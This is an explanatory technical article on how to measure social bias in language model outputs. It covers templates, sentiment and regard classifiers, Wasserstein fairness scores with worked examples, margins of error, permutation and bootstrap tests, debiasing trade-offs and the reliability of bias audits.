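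The method needs some changes for models like GPT-2, which read from left to right and can't use an occupation that comes after the pronoun. The occupation has to come first, as in "The programmer said that", and a word such as "person" can replace it for the baseline. This is close to Kurita's correction but not identical, since "person" has associations of its own. If a tested word consists of several tokens, researchers usually multiply their probabilities, as *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) does for the same kind of score.

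### Rating sampled text for sentiment

A next-word probability can't show whether the rest of the text is warm or contemptuous, so the researcher has to let the model continue writing. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.0. The Gopher team used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8, which excludes roughly the least likely fifth of the probability at each step. This makes strange continuations, perhaps including some of the nastiest, less common, so the two papers' bias figures aren't directly comparable.

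Huang and colleagues used three classifiers to score the 730,000 texts, which were too many for people to read. The accuracy figures below are for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labeled by people. The last column shows how well each classifier's ranking of 100 generated sentences matched people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

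| Classifier | How it scores a text | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | A commercial classifier | – | 0.75 |
| BERT-based | A version of BERT trained on the film reviews | 92.7% | 0.79 |
| Opinion words | Positive words as a share of all opinion words | 69.6% | 0.67 |

The third classifier only counts words from a positive list and a negative list. A text with p positive words and n negative words scores p / (p + n), and a text with neither scores 0.5. The scores are crude, since a text with one positive word and no negative ones scores 1, the same as a text with nine. They are also spread differently over the scale than the other classifiers' scores, so a difference of 0.1 on one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.1 on another.

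Correlations of 0.67 to 0.79 are decent, considering that the raters didn't agree very well with each other. Two people rated each sentence, and their average agreement on sentiment was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the texts are hard to rate. For example, the news model continued "You are an accountant, and you" with a passage that included the words "question the checklist for a public kitchen diet", and it isn't clear what score this deserves.

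### When the classifier has the same bias

The correlations show that the classifiers work reasonably well on average. Measuring bias depends more on whether they make the same errors for every group, which an overall correlation doesn't reveal.

Suppose a classifier scores any text that mentions Syria 0.1 too low. Even if a model wrote the same texts about Syria and Denmark, apart from the name, the researcher would find a gap of about 0.1 between the two countries. The classifier's correlation with human ratings would barely drop, because few of the 100 test sentences would mention Syria.

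Classifiers can acquire this kind of error the same way language models acquire biases. If a country's name appears mostly in bad news, a classifier trained on that text may learn to treat the name itself as negative. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad that found systematic race and gender biases across more than 200 sentiment-analysis systems.

Gopher showed a similar problem when its developers gave it 20 labelled examples and asked it to identify toxic comments. It was poor at telling harmless comments about Muslims from toxic comments about other subjects, and tended to call the harmless ones toxic. It made the opposite error with comments about atheists, labelling too many toxic ones as harmless. Researchers who use one language model to grade another should check for these errors.

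One partial remedy is to hide the group from the classifier. The Gopher team scored only the continuation, not the prompt, which always names the group. But the continuation may name it again. Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person", and professions and religions with "XYZ", before scoring. Indirect clues remain. For example, Gopher's texts about Syria often mentioned Damascus, and a classifier could have learned to react to that as well.

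The opinion-word count is a useful check because it can't learn such associations. Its word list contains no names of countries, occupations or people, and it scores "wonderful" the same way whether the sentence is about a sheriff or a baker. It is the least accurate of the three classifiers, but its errors have different causes. If the count and a trained classifier both rate more of the texts about one group as negative, bias in the trained classifier can't be the whole explanation. If only the trained classifier shows a gap, the researcher should read some of the texts before attributing the gap to the language model.

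Human ratings provide another check. Huang and colleagues had people rate 50 texts per prompt from one of their own models, then computed the distance between the ratings for the two prompts in each pair. It was 0.333 between "designer" and "accountant" and 0.291 between "Libya" and "Iceland". The samples are small and the researchers tested only these two pairs, but the gaps clearly aren't just a product of the automated scoring.

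### Sentiment and regard

A sentiment score measures the tone of a text, and a text with a negative tone may still portray a person favorably. For the GPT-3 paper, researchers scored the sentiment of words that appeared unusually often with each racial group. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models. The researchers warn that a discussion of slavery will contain many negative words, which lower the score for Black people even if the text is sympathetic to them.

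Similarly, Gopher's texts about white people had low sentiment scores, and the words that set them apart from texts about Black people included "racist", "racism" and "privilege". A sentence condemning racism counts as negative, but it doesn't express a low opinion of everyone it mentions, so making the sentiment classifier more accurate wouldn't fix the problem.

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring regard, meaning how well or badly a text makes a group look, instead of sentiment. In their main example, two widely used sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", where XYZ stands for any group, as neutral because it contains no emotional words, although most people would think less of someone described this way. One can also be positive when the other is negative. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive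 sentiment and negative regard, and "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has the reverse.

To build a classifier for regard, Sheng and colleagues wrote ten templates. Five were about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five were about occupations, such as "XYZ worked as". They filled each template with each of six groups: women, men, Black people, white people, gay people and straight people. For each of the 60 resulting prompts, they picked six generated texts, three that the sentiment program VADER had rated positive and three it had rated negative. They cut each text to at most one sentence and replaced the group with XYZ so that the group couldn't influence the annotators.

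Three people labelled each of the 360 texts for sentiment and for regard. The researchers took the majority label and kept the 302 texts that came out as positive, neutral or negative. They then calculated how closely the measures agreed:

| Comparison | Respect prompts | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| People's sentiment labels and people's regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER's sentiment scores and people's regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 |

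Sentiment is therefore a good substitute for regard when the text is a description full of adjectives. It is a worse substitute when the text is about someone's job, because job descriptions tend to use neutral words even for work that people look down on. Huang's occupation test differs slightly, since its prompts already supply the occupation, but it relies on sentiment in a setting where tone can easily fail to match social standing.

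The true fit in occupation prompts may be worse than 0.70, because the researchers included only texts that VADER had rated positive or negative. Sentiment programs rate sentences like the one about the pimp as neutral, so the annotators probably never saw the cases where sentiment misses something.

Sheng and colleagues used 212 of the texts to train a version of BERT to recognise regard, 60 to tune it and 30 to test it. It was right about 78% of the time on respect prompts and 79% on occupation prompts, but with so few test texts, the true accuracy could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. When they applied it to GPT-2's texts, groups differed more in negative regard than in negative sentiment, so a study that uses sentiment alone may underestimate bias. The direction of a difference could also depend on the prompt. Men got more negative regard than women in the respect prompts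 but less in the occupation prompts, where "prostitute" came up frequently.

Dhamala and colleagues used the regard classifier only for gender and for Black and white Americans, because its training examples covered few other groups. Extending it to ten countries or 29 occupations would require new labels. The labels also reflect the annotators' views of what is respectable. A text that describes a sex worker sympathetically may still get low regard because of the job.

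### Asking the model for an answer

A post-trained model will usually answer a question, which makes the test much simpler to run. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues) tests 40 jobs with 25 explicit prompts and 25 implicit ones. The explicit prompts ask for a gender, as in "Picture a firefighter. What is the firefighter's gender? Answer with one word." The implicit prompts ask the model to talk about the last time it met a firefighter and supply the start of its answer, "I recently met a firefighter." The model's next word is likely to be a pronoun.

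The study uses 20 jobs held mostly by women and 20 held mostly by men, based on American employment statistics from 2021. On average, women make up 89.2% of workers in the first group of jobs, and men make up 94.4% in the second. Choosing jobs by statistics avoids asking annotators what counts as a stereotype.

Their main argument concerns how researchers pair templates with stereotypes. Some older tests use sentences written with one particular stereotype in mind. One StereoSet example begins "She was confident in" and later mentions a "boys club". If a model predicts "herself", the reason could be the word "confident" or simply the "she" at the start.

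Using different templates for different jobs can produce a false result. Suppose a model ignores jobs altogether, but writes "he" 80% of the time in template A and 40% in template B. A researcher who uses A for firefighters and B for nurses will find a 40-point gap and attribute it to the jobs. If the researcher puts each job into both templates, firefighters and nurses both average 60%, and the gap disappears.

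Chen and colleagues express this in the notation of causal inference. They write do(job) to show that the researcher has set the job independently of the template:

P(gender | do(job)) ≈ average over all templates t of P(gender | job, t)

This works because every job appears in every template. Huang and colleagues also put each occupation into each of their ten occupation templates. But this doesn't make the templates neutral. Chen and colleagues noticed that models tend to predict "he" when the person actively does something, as in "gave me suggestions". If all the templates were like this, every job would look more male, so the comparison between jobs would be more reliable than the overall percentage.

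The researchers also prefer to give the model a job and test which gender it produces, rather than give it a gender and look for a stereotype. Only a few words indicate gender, but the same stereotype can be phrased in countless ways, such as "He served in the military" and "He was a soldier." However, this test measures the association in only one direction. A model could make every nurse a woman and still give most of the women in its stories other jobs.

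Chen and colleagues asked the models questions, but read the probabilities of words such as "male", "woman" and "they" instead of collecting written answers, so their version still requires an open model. They sorted the words into male, female and "diverse", which covers both non-binary and unspecified gender, and rescaled the three totals to add up to 100%. The table shows how often the models in two of their five pairs gave the gender of the majority in the job.

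| Model | Female answers for women's jobs, explicit | Same, implicit | Male answers for men's jobs, explicit | Same, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 54.4% | 55.3% | 84.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 85.3% | 86.2% | 96.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 86.9% | 64.0% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, post-trained | 80.7% | 75.0% | 88.5% | 73.0% |

The result can depend heavily on the type of prompt. For the same women's jobs, the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B gave female answers 86.9% of the time when prompts were explicit and 64.0% when they were implicit.

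Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training tends to amplify bias, because it usually raised the share of female answers for women's jobs. That is true if the standard is an even split. But women hold 89.2% of those jobs, and post-training moved Llama-3-8B's answers from about 55% female to about 86%, much closer to women's actual share. The paper deliberately doesn't define how an unbiased model should behave, and without that definition "amplifies bias" is too strong a conclusion.

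A one-word answer also exaggerates small leanings. Someone who knows that 60% of people in a job are women, and has to name one gender, will sensibly guess "female" every time without believing that all of them are women. One of the explicit prompts asks for the gender of "the typical" worker, which is close to a question about statistics. An implicit prompt is more like ordinary writing, so its percentages are a better guide to how often women and men will appear in a model's stories.

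Rescaling creates the same problem here as with "accountant is". If a post-trained model would normally decline to guess, the listed words may have very little total probability, but their probabilities still add up to 100% after rescaling. Researchers should report the original total next to the result.

Instructions in the prompt can also change a post-trained model's answers. In a small trial by Chen and colleagues with ten templates, and without such instructions, the post-trained Llama-3-8B gave male answers to 97.8% of explicit questions about men's jobs. When the prompt told it to assume that all genders are equally represented in every profession and to write about them with equal probability, this share fell to 16.4%, and 75.9% of the answers were in the "diverse" category. The base version's share fell only from 86.7% to 63.1%. A chatbot's hidden instructions could have a similar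 effect, so a finished product's score may reflect those instructions as much as anything the model learned in training.

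## Computing the bias score and its margin of error

Once a classifier has rated the texts, each prompt has a list of sentiment scores (1,000 in Huang and colleagues' test). The researcher then has to calculate a single figure for how much two of these lists differ, and work out how much of that figure is due to chance.

### From one threshold to all of them

The simplest approach is to pick a threshold and count every text that scores above it as positive. If 60% of the baker texts score above 0.5 and 45% of the accountant texts do, the gap is 15 percentage points. Researchers use the term "demographic parity" for a gap of zero. They mostly apply it to decisions such as lending, where the threshold determines who gets a loan.

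Generated text has no natural threshold like this. Two prompts could match at 0.5 and differ a lot at 0.8. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, therefore ask for equal rates at every threshold, which they call strong demographic parity. A model meets this standard only if both groups have exactly the same distribution of scores. To measure how far a model falls short, they take the gap at each threshold τ between 0 and 1, ignore its sign, and average:

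W₁(a, b) = average over all τ of | P(S_a > τ) − P(S_b > τ) |

Here S_a and S_b are the scores of texts from prompts a and b. Jiang and colleagues prove that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, moving one text's score from 0.3 to 0.5 changes whether it counts as positive at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 and at no others. The fraction of thresholds affected is 0.2, the same as the distance the score moved. Huang's paper, which Jiang co-wrote, applies the same measure to sentiment.

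The 0.13 between GPT-2's accountant and baker texts means that the share of texts that count as positive differed by 13 percentage points, averaged over all thresholds.

The calculation is easy when both lists have the same length. *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples* (2025) pairs the lowest score in one list with the lowest in the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then averages the gaps.

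Comparing means would be easier still, but it can miss large differences between the scores. Suppose one prompt produces an insult scoring 0.1 and a compliment scoring 0.9, while another produces two neutral texts scoring 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but pairing the scores in sorted order gives two gaps of 0.4, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.4. Calculating the distance from thresholds gives the same answer. At thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, half of the first prompt's texts and all of the second's count as positive. Between 0.5 and 0.9, half of the first prompt's texts and none of the second's do. The proportions therefore differ by 0.5 over 0.8 of the range, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

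The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the size of the difference in means, but it has no sign. It doesn't show which prompt got the more positive texts, so it makes sense to publish both measures. A researcher could also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions at any single threshold. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) trace the connections between this statistic and the Wasserstein distance in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*.

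Real results also depend on which texts a researcher averages. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, had GPT-2 write 20 texts per prompt and divided one group's average toxicity by another's. The ratio of toxicity for Hispanic and Latino Americans to toxicity for European Americans was 1.32 when they used only the most toxic text for each prompt, and 1.05 when they used the ten most toxic. The difference between the groups was mostly in the most toxic texts, so averaging all 20 would have diluted it.

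The toxicity ratio between Sikhism and Hinduism was 18 for 10-token texts and 3.8 for 40-token texts. A ratio can change this much when its denominator is close to zero, so it's a poor guide to the size of a difference.

### Averaging the distances

With 29 occupations there are 406 possible pairs, and ten templates turn those into 4,060 distances. The individual fairness score (I.F.) is their average:

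I.F. = 2 / (M × K × (K − 1)) × Σ over templates Σ over pairs W₁(P_a, P_b)

M is the number of templates, K is the number of words in the slot, and P_a is the distribution of scores for word a in one template. Each template has K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into a mean. The name comes from the principle that similar individuals should get similar treatment, where the "individuals" here are two prompts that differ in one word.

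The group fairness score (G.F.) compares each group with everybody:

G.F. = (1/K) × Σ over groups W₁(P_a, P_all)

This time P_a contains group a's scores pooled from all the templates, and P_all contains the scores of all groups. Each occupation and each country is its own group, but names are divided into only two groups, male and female.

G.F. combines scores across templates, so opposite gaps can cancel. Suppose bakers always score 0.7 and accountants 0.5 in one template, and the reverse is true in another. The distance is 0.2 in both templates, so I.F. is 0.2. But each occupation's combined scores are half 0.5 and half 0.7, so G.F. is zero. This could easily happen with real templates, since a model may produce positive text about a group in one context and negative text in another.

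G.F. also can't exceed I.F. when every group has the same number of texts, because the pooled scores include each group's own scores. With two groups of equal size, as for names, G.F. is exactly half the distance between them. A lower G.F. for names than for occupations therefore doesn't show that the model is fairer about gender than about jobs. Comparisons only make sense between models tested on the same slot with the same score.

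An average can also hide a single bad pair. If 405 pairs of occupations had a distance of 0.01 and one had 0.5, the average would be 0.011. Huang and colleagues' formal definition of a fair model is stricter than their score because it requires every distance to stay below some limit ε, but they leave the choice of ε open and report averages.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes four texts for each of three occupations, using one template.

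| Occupation | Sorted scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Accountant | 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Nurse | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.55 |

For the baker and the accountant, the gaps between the sorted scores are 0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The same method gives 0.1 both for the baker and the nurse and for the accountant and the nurse. So I.F. is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.133.

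In this example, each distance equals the difference in means because one occupation in each pair scores at least as high as the other at every rank. For instance, the accountant and the nurse tie at the two middle ranks, and the nurse scores higher at the lowest and highest ranks.

G.F. compares each occupation's scores with the pooled scores, which are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each occupation has four scores, so we repeat each one three times to match the twelve pooled scores. The accountant's list becomes three scores of 0.1, three of 0.5 and six of 0.6. The position-by-position gaps between this list and the pooled list add up to 1.2, and dividing by 12 gives a distance of 0.1. The baker's distance is also 0.1 and the nurse's is 0.05, so G.F., the average of the three distances, is 0.25 / 3, or 0.083.

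### Sampling noise

If a researcher runs the same prompt twice, the model will write different texts, so the two lists of scores will differ and the distance between them will be above zero.

To estimate this noise, let F be the true share of scores below some threshold. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that the observed share in a sample of n texts has a variance of F(1 − F)/n. The gap between two samples has twice that variance. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging the size of the gap over all thresholds gives a typical distance of about 0.44/√n, or 0.014 with 1,000 texts per prompt, 0.044 with 100, and 0.063 with 50. The noise is smaller if scores bunch together and larger if they pile up at both ends.

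Averaging over thousands of pairs doesn't remove the noise, because a distance can't be negative. If a model treated all 29 occupations alike and its scores were evenly spread, its I.F. would still be about 0.014. Noise matters less for large gaps, because when bakers score higher than accountants throughout the range, for example, random errors are about as likely to shrink the distance as to increase it.

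Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of how much a classifier's accuracy varies between groups. They simulated 5,000 people, divided them evenly into groups, and tested six common measures as the number of groups varied from 5 to 150. All six exaggerated the differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups because each group contained fewer people. A model could therefore look more biased about language than about age just because there are more languages than age bands.

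Every model in a comparison must have the same number of texts per prompt, because a model with 100 texts per prompt will tend to get a worse I.F. than the identical model with 1,000.

Noise affects G.F. less because G.F. combines the templates. With 10,000 texts per occupation, the noise in each group's distance is about 0.003. *Scaling Language Models* reports G.F. from 100 texts per prompt. With around 30 occupation templates, that gives about 3,000 texts per occupation and noise of roughly 0.006.

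Noise matters much more in Huang and colleagues' human-rated test, which had only 50 texts per prompt. They compared their news model before and after debiasing, which meant training it further with a penalty for treating the two slot words differently. People labelled each text negative, neutral or positive, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Pair | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and accountant | 0.333 | 0.056 |
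| Libya and Iceland | 0.291 | 0.155 |

The distance of 0.333 is about five times the typical noise for evenly spread scores, so the original gap is real. The distance of 0.056 is slightly less than two identical prompts would produce on average, so it is consistent with either no gap or a small one.

The country result is less clear. Labels with only three values are noisier than evenly spread scores. If the labels split equally between the three values, chance alone would produce a distance of 0.075 on average, and one of 0.155 or more about 6% of the time. Two people rated each text, and averaging their labels would reduce the noise somewhat. The fall of 0.136, from 0.291 to 0.155, is also uncertain because both figures contain error. Its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is roughly 0.08 to 0.12. The evidence for a reduction in bias is good for the two occupations but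 weak for the two countries, although Huang and colleagues conclude that both tests demonstrate one.

### Shuffling the labels

A researcher doesn't have to assume that scores are evenly spread, because the scores themselves can provide an estimate of the noise. If the slot word made no difference, it wouldn't matter which texts carried the label "baker" and which carried "accountant". The researcher can therefore do the following:

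1. Compute the distance between the two lists.
2. Put all the scores together, assign the labels at random, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, say 999.
4. Count the real labelling as one more shuffle, and find the share of all 1,000 distances that are at least as large as the real one.

*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) uses this procedure for a related distance, counting the real labelling as one of the shuffles. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the share is below 5%. The average shuffled distance estimates the score that the model would have got without any bias.

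The worked example shows that a small sample can mislead. There are 35 ways to divide the eight baker and accountant texts into two groups of four. In 23 of them, the distance is at least 0.2, the distance with the real labels. The average over all 35 is 0.197, so the example's apparent preference for bakers is about what random labels would produce.

It's better to report the real score and the shuffled average side by side than to subtract the average from the score. Noise inflates large distances less than small ones, so subtracting overcorrects when the gap is large.

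Some recent bias studies include checks like this. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which generates 25 texts per prompt, uses a randomisation test for significance and draws 95% intervals around its results. But an interval only helps if researchers take it into account when they interpret the scores. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), four models' scores averaged 7.633 for Arabic names and 7.540 for Anglo names. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to 0.204. This includes zero, so there may be no real difference, yet the paper describes a "reversal" and suggests that training against ethnic bias may explain it.

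With enough texts, researchers become more likely to mistake a statistically significant gap for an important one. At 1,000 texts per prompt, a distance of 0.03 will often be statistically significant, but it means the share of positive texts differs by 3 percentage points on average. Significance shows that a gap exists, but the researcher still has to argue that it is big enough to matter.

### Resampling templates and words

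Shuffling covers only the noise from the model's random choice of texts. The choice of templates adds uncertainty of its own.

If the distance between two occupations averages 0.10 over ten templates, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between templates, the standard error from the choice of templates is 0.05/√10, or about 0.016. Generating a million texts per prompt wouldn't reduce this error, but using 40 templates would halve it. Similarly, *Scaling Language Models* found in early trials that using more templates with fewer texts each gave slightly less noisy trends in average sentiment.

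Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw ten templates at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recompute I.F. on that set. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two models, they use the same draw of templates for both and record the difference in scores each time. The effect of a template that makes every model look biased then largely cancels out in the difference. Ten templates are few for a bootstrap, so the interval is rough and probably too narrow.

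The researcher needs to resample the slot words as well only if the claim is about occupations in general, not just these 29, because another 29 could give a different score. A word drawn twice forms a pair with itself at a distance of zero. Such pairs lower the average, so the researcher should leave them out.

Bootstrapping the texts is riskier. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups for which a classifier had the same true accuracy, so the real variation between groups was zero. The ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals should have contained this true value in about 95% of runs, but they contained it in none of 1,000. The original sample already contains noise, and resampling adds more, which pushes the whole interval upwards. After Lum and colleagues subtracted the noise from both sources, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

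The correction can also change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They then measured how the share of high earners it correctly identified varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences, but the corrected ones included zero. Their formula applies to variances, not Wasserstein distances, but an I.F. with an ordinary bootstrap interval has the same weakness.

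An interval also reflects only what the researcher varied. Akyürek and colleagues used two sentiment programs to compare GPT-2's texts about women and men on the same set of prompts. One gave a ratio of 1.03, slightly in favour of women, and the other gave 0.94, slightly in favour of men. Resampling texts or templates would not have revealed that the direction of the result depended on the choice of program.

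### A model that ignores the slot

Huang and colleagues' attempts to reduce bias show that a model really can get a better score by paying less attention to the slot.

They first trained a model in the normal way. They then continued training it on passages that contained words from the test lists, such as occupations, with an added penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness loss

Training minimises the total loss, in which λ sets the weight of the fairness loss. For each passage, the program swaps the slot word for another, such as "baker" for "accountant", and compares the model's internal numbers after the two versions. In embedding regularisation, the fairness loss measures how much these numbers differ. In sentiment regularisation, a small classifier first extracts the information about sentiment, and the loss counts only differences in that. This is meant to let the model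 keep writing about ovens for bakers and taxes for accountants, as long as the tone is similar.

Both methods lowered I.F. and G.F., and a larger λ generally lowered them further. But the texts also became less and less relevant to the occupation. The table gives the results for the news model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Version | Texts similar to the prompt | Texts mentioning the occupation | Perplexity |
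|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| Embedding, λ = 1 | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| Sentiment, λ = 100 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 17.7 |
| Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |

Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality, barely changed, so it did not reveal this loss. The loss was even greater for the Wikipedia model, whose share of texts mentioning the occupation fell from 24.3% to between 2% and 4% at the strongest settings. In the name test, embedding regularisation with λ = 100 cut the share of texts mentioning the name from 53.5% to 0.2%.

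Huang and colleagues give an extreme example from embedding regularisation with λ = 1,000. They gave the model "I got a new job as a", followed by "sheriff" or "designer", and used the same random numbers to sample both continuations. Both began with the same words about "a hiring and replication at the SureStart" and later included an admission of an error of judgment. The occupation had almost no effect on the model's output.

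In the human-rated test, the news model whose distance fell from 0.333 to 0.056 used sentiment regularisation with λ = 100. Its share of texts similar to the prompt had dropped by 40%, so part of the improvement may come from the model's text depending less on whether the person is a designer or an accountant. The matching version for countries lost only 14% of its similar texts, and its measured bias also fell by less. These two cases fit the trade-off but are too few to establish a pattern.

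Sentiment regularisation handles the trade-off better than embedding regularisation. At about the same I.F., its texts stayed closer to the prompt. So it's possible, at least to some extent, to reduce bias without making the model ignore the prompt.

The similarity check is crude. It converts the prompt and the text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes the text if the two lists have a similarity of at least 0.4. The text about meeting a baker friend to bake cookies failed with a score of 0.301, though it is obviously about baking. The check had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of relevance, which is good enough for comparing versions of a model but not for judging single texts. A bias score should always be reported with a measure of relevance, because a model that writes text unrelated to the prompt can otherwise appear fair.

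### Equal treatment or labour statistics

An I.F. of zero means that the tone is the same whichever word fills the slot, so the reference point is equal treatment. For tests that link gender and jobs, researchers can use labour statistics instead, which considerably changes how biased GPT-2 appears.

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) used the smallest GPT-2 to complete prompts such as "The woman works as a" and "The Black man works as a", generating 7,000 sentences per prompt. Including prompts with names, they collected 396,000 sentences and extracted the job titles. GPT-2 did badly by the standard of equal treatment. Over 90% of its software engineers were men and over 90% of its prostitutes were women. Only writers, reporters and sales representatives were split about evenly between men and women. Eight jobs made up half of the results for women, compared with 16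 for men.

The researchers then matched 44 of the 50 most common job titles to US labour statistics for 2019. For most jobs, GPT-2's share of women was close to the real one. Where the two differed, GPT-2's share was usually closer to an even split. On average, it overestimated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they make up less than a quarter of workers, and underestimated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they make up more than three quarters.

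That comparison starts from a job and looks at who does it. Starting from a woman and looking at her job gives a less flattering result. GPT-2 made 14% of women waitresses and 11% nurses, while about 4% of working American women are nurses. Its five most common jobs for women covered 41% of its sentences about them, but the top five in the real workforce cover only 17%. For men the figures were 24% and 14%. So even with labour statistics as the reference, GPT-2 can look less stereotyped than reality or more, depending on the direction of the question. (The word "waitress" exaggerates the result a little, since it already implies a woman.)

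Comparing a model's output with labour statistics requires choosing a country. Kirk and colleagues chose American statistics partly because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, and about half of Reddit's traffic comes from the United States. The statistics leave out informal work, so they have no figure to compare with how often GPT-2 describes people as prostitutes. They also reflect past discrimination, so a model that matches them perfectly will reproduce the effects of that discrimination in its writing.

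The people described in text aren't a representative sample of the population. GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for this to be true of the US, each of its roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres would have to employ more than 70 monks. Writers seldom call a man Buddhist unless his religion matters to the story, so sentences about "the Buddhist man" will include a lot of monks. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 leaned towards gender balance because a male nurse may get an article for being unusual.

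Equal treatment assumes that no difference between the groups should affect the property being measured. This is easy to defend for Jake and Emily, because neither name is a reason to write a gloomier sentence. It's harder to defend for Syria and Denmark if the template is about the news. For occupations, it depends on the template. "Working as a/an ___ is" prompts an opinion about the job, and some jobs are more pleasant than others, but "I met a/an ___, and we" gives little reason for a difference.

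Kirk and colleagues say that models certainly shouldn't make occupational segregation worse, but that it's less clear whether they should reflect existing inequality or correct it. Labour statistics can't settle this for sentiment, because they don't show how positive a sentence about an accountant should be. A job satisfaction survey might provide a reference for the template about working as an accountant, but not for the one about meeting one. Equal treatment is therefore the only practical reference for most of Huang's templates.

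## Checking whether the score holds beyond the test prompts

Even a bias score with a narrow margin of error describes only how one model responded to one set of prompts. People who use the score probably also want to know whether it would be the same on new prompts of the same kind, whether a different test of the same bias would give a similar result, and whether the score predicts what the model writes when people use it. Researchers have to check these separately, because a test can do well on one and badly on the others.

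### Ten tests of ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large. The tests had 12 to 40 items each, 268 in total, about gender in 40 occupations. They ran every item three times at temperature 0 and converted the results to a common scale. A positive score means the answers favour men or match the stereotype, and a negative score means they favour women.

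| Test | What the model does | Average size of bias | Average with sign | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imaginary person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
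| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes references | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.04 | 0.00 | −1.89 |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups | near 0 | – | 0.39 |
| BBQ | Answers questions that lack the needed facts | near 0 | – | −0.87 |

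Guey and colleagues ignore the sign of each model's score before averaging, so noise alone would put the 95% interval around the average size above zero. The interval therefore doesn't support their claim that the first eight tests detect bias.

The average with its sign is more informative. When the researchers resampled the items, the first five tests in the table kept the same direction at least 95% of the time. BOLD did so 90% of the time, but its lean is tiny. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval kept their direction only about half the time, as expected by chance. The models' scores on these two tests also don't repeat from one set of items to another, as they should if the models had real biases in opposite directions. So the first five tests provide good evidence of bias.

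The reliability column shows how well the scores repeat. To get split-half reliability, a researcher divides a test's items into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that the models which look most biased on one half also look most biased on the other. Each half is shorter than the full test and therefore noisier, so researchers adjust the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula:

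reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.40 between the halves, for example, gives a reliability of 0.57. The formula magnifies negative correlations, which is why Discrim-Eval has an impossible reliability of −1.89. Any negative reliability means the test has no usable signal about which models are more biased.

Only Hiring and WinoBias reached even moderate reliability, and the estimates are very rough because the tests have so few items. The 95% interval for Hiring runs from −0.54 to 0.97. BiasAsker's estimate of 0.39 comes almost entirely from one unusual model. In every test, differences between models accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from differences between items.

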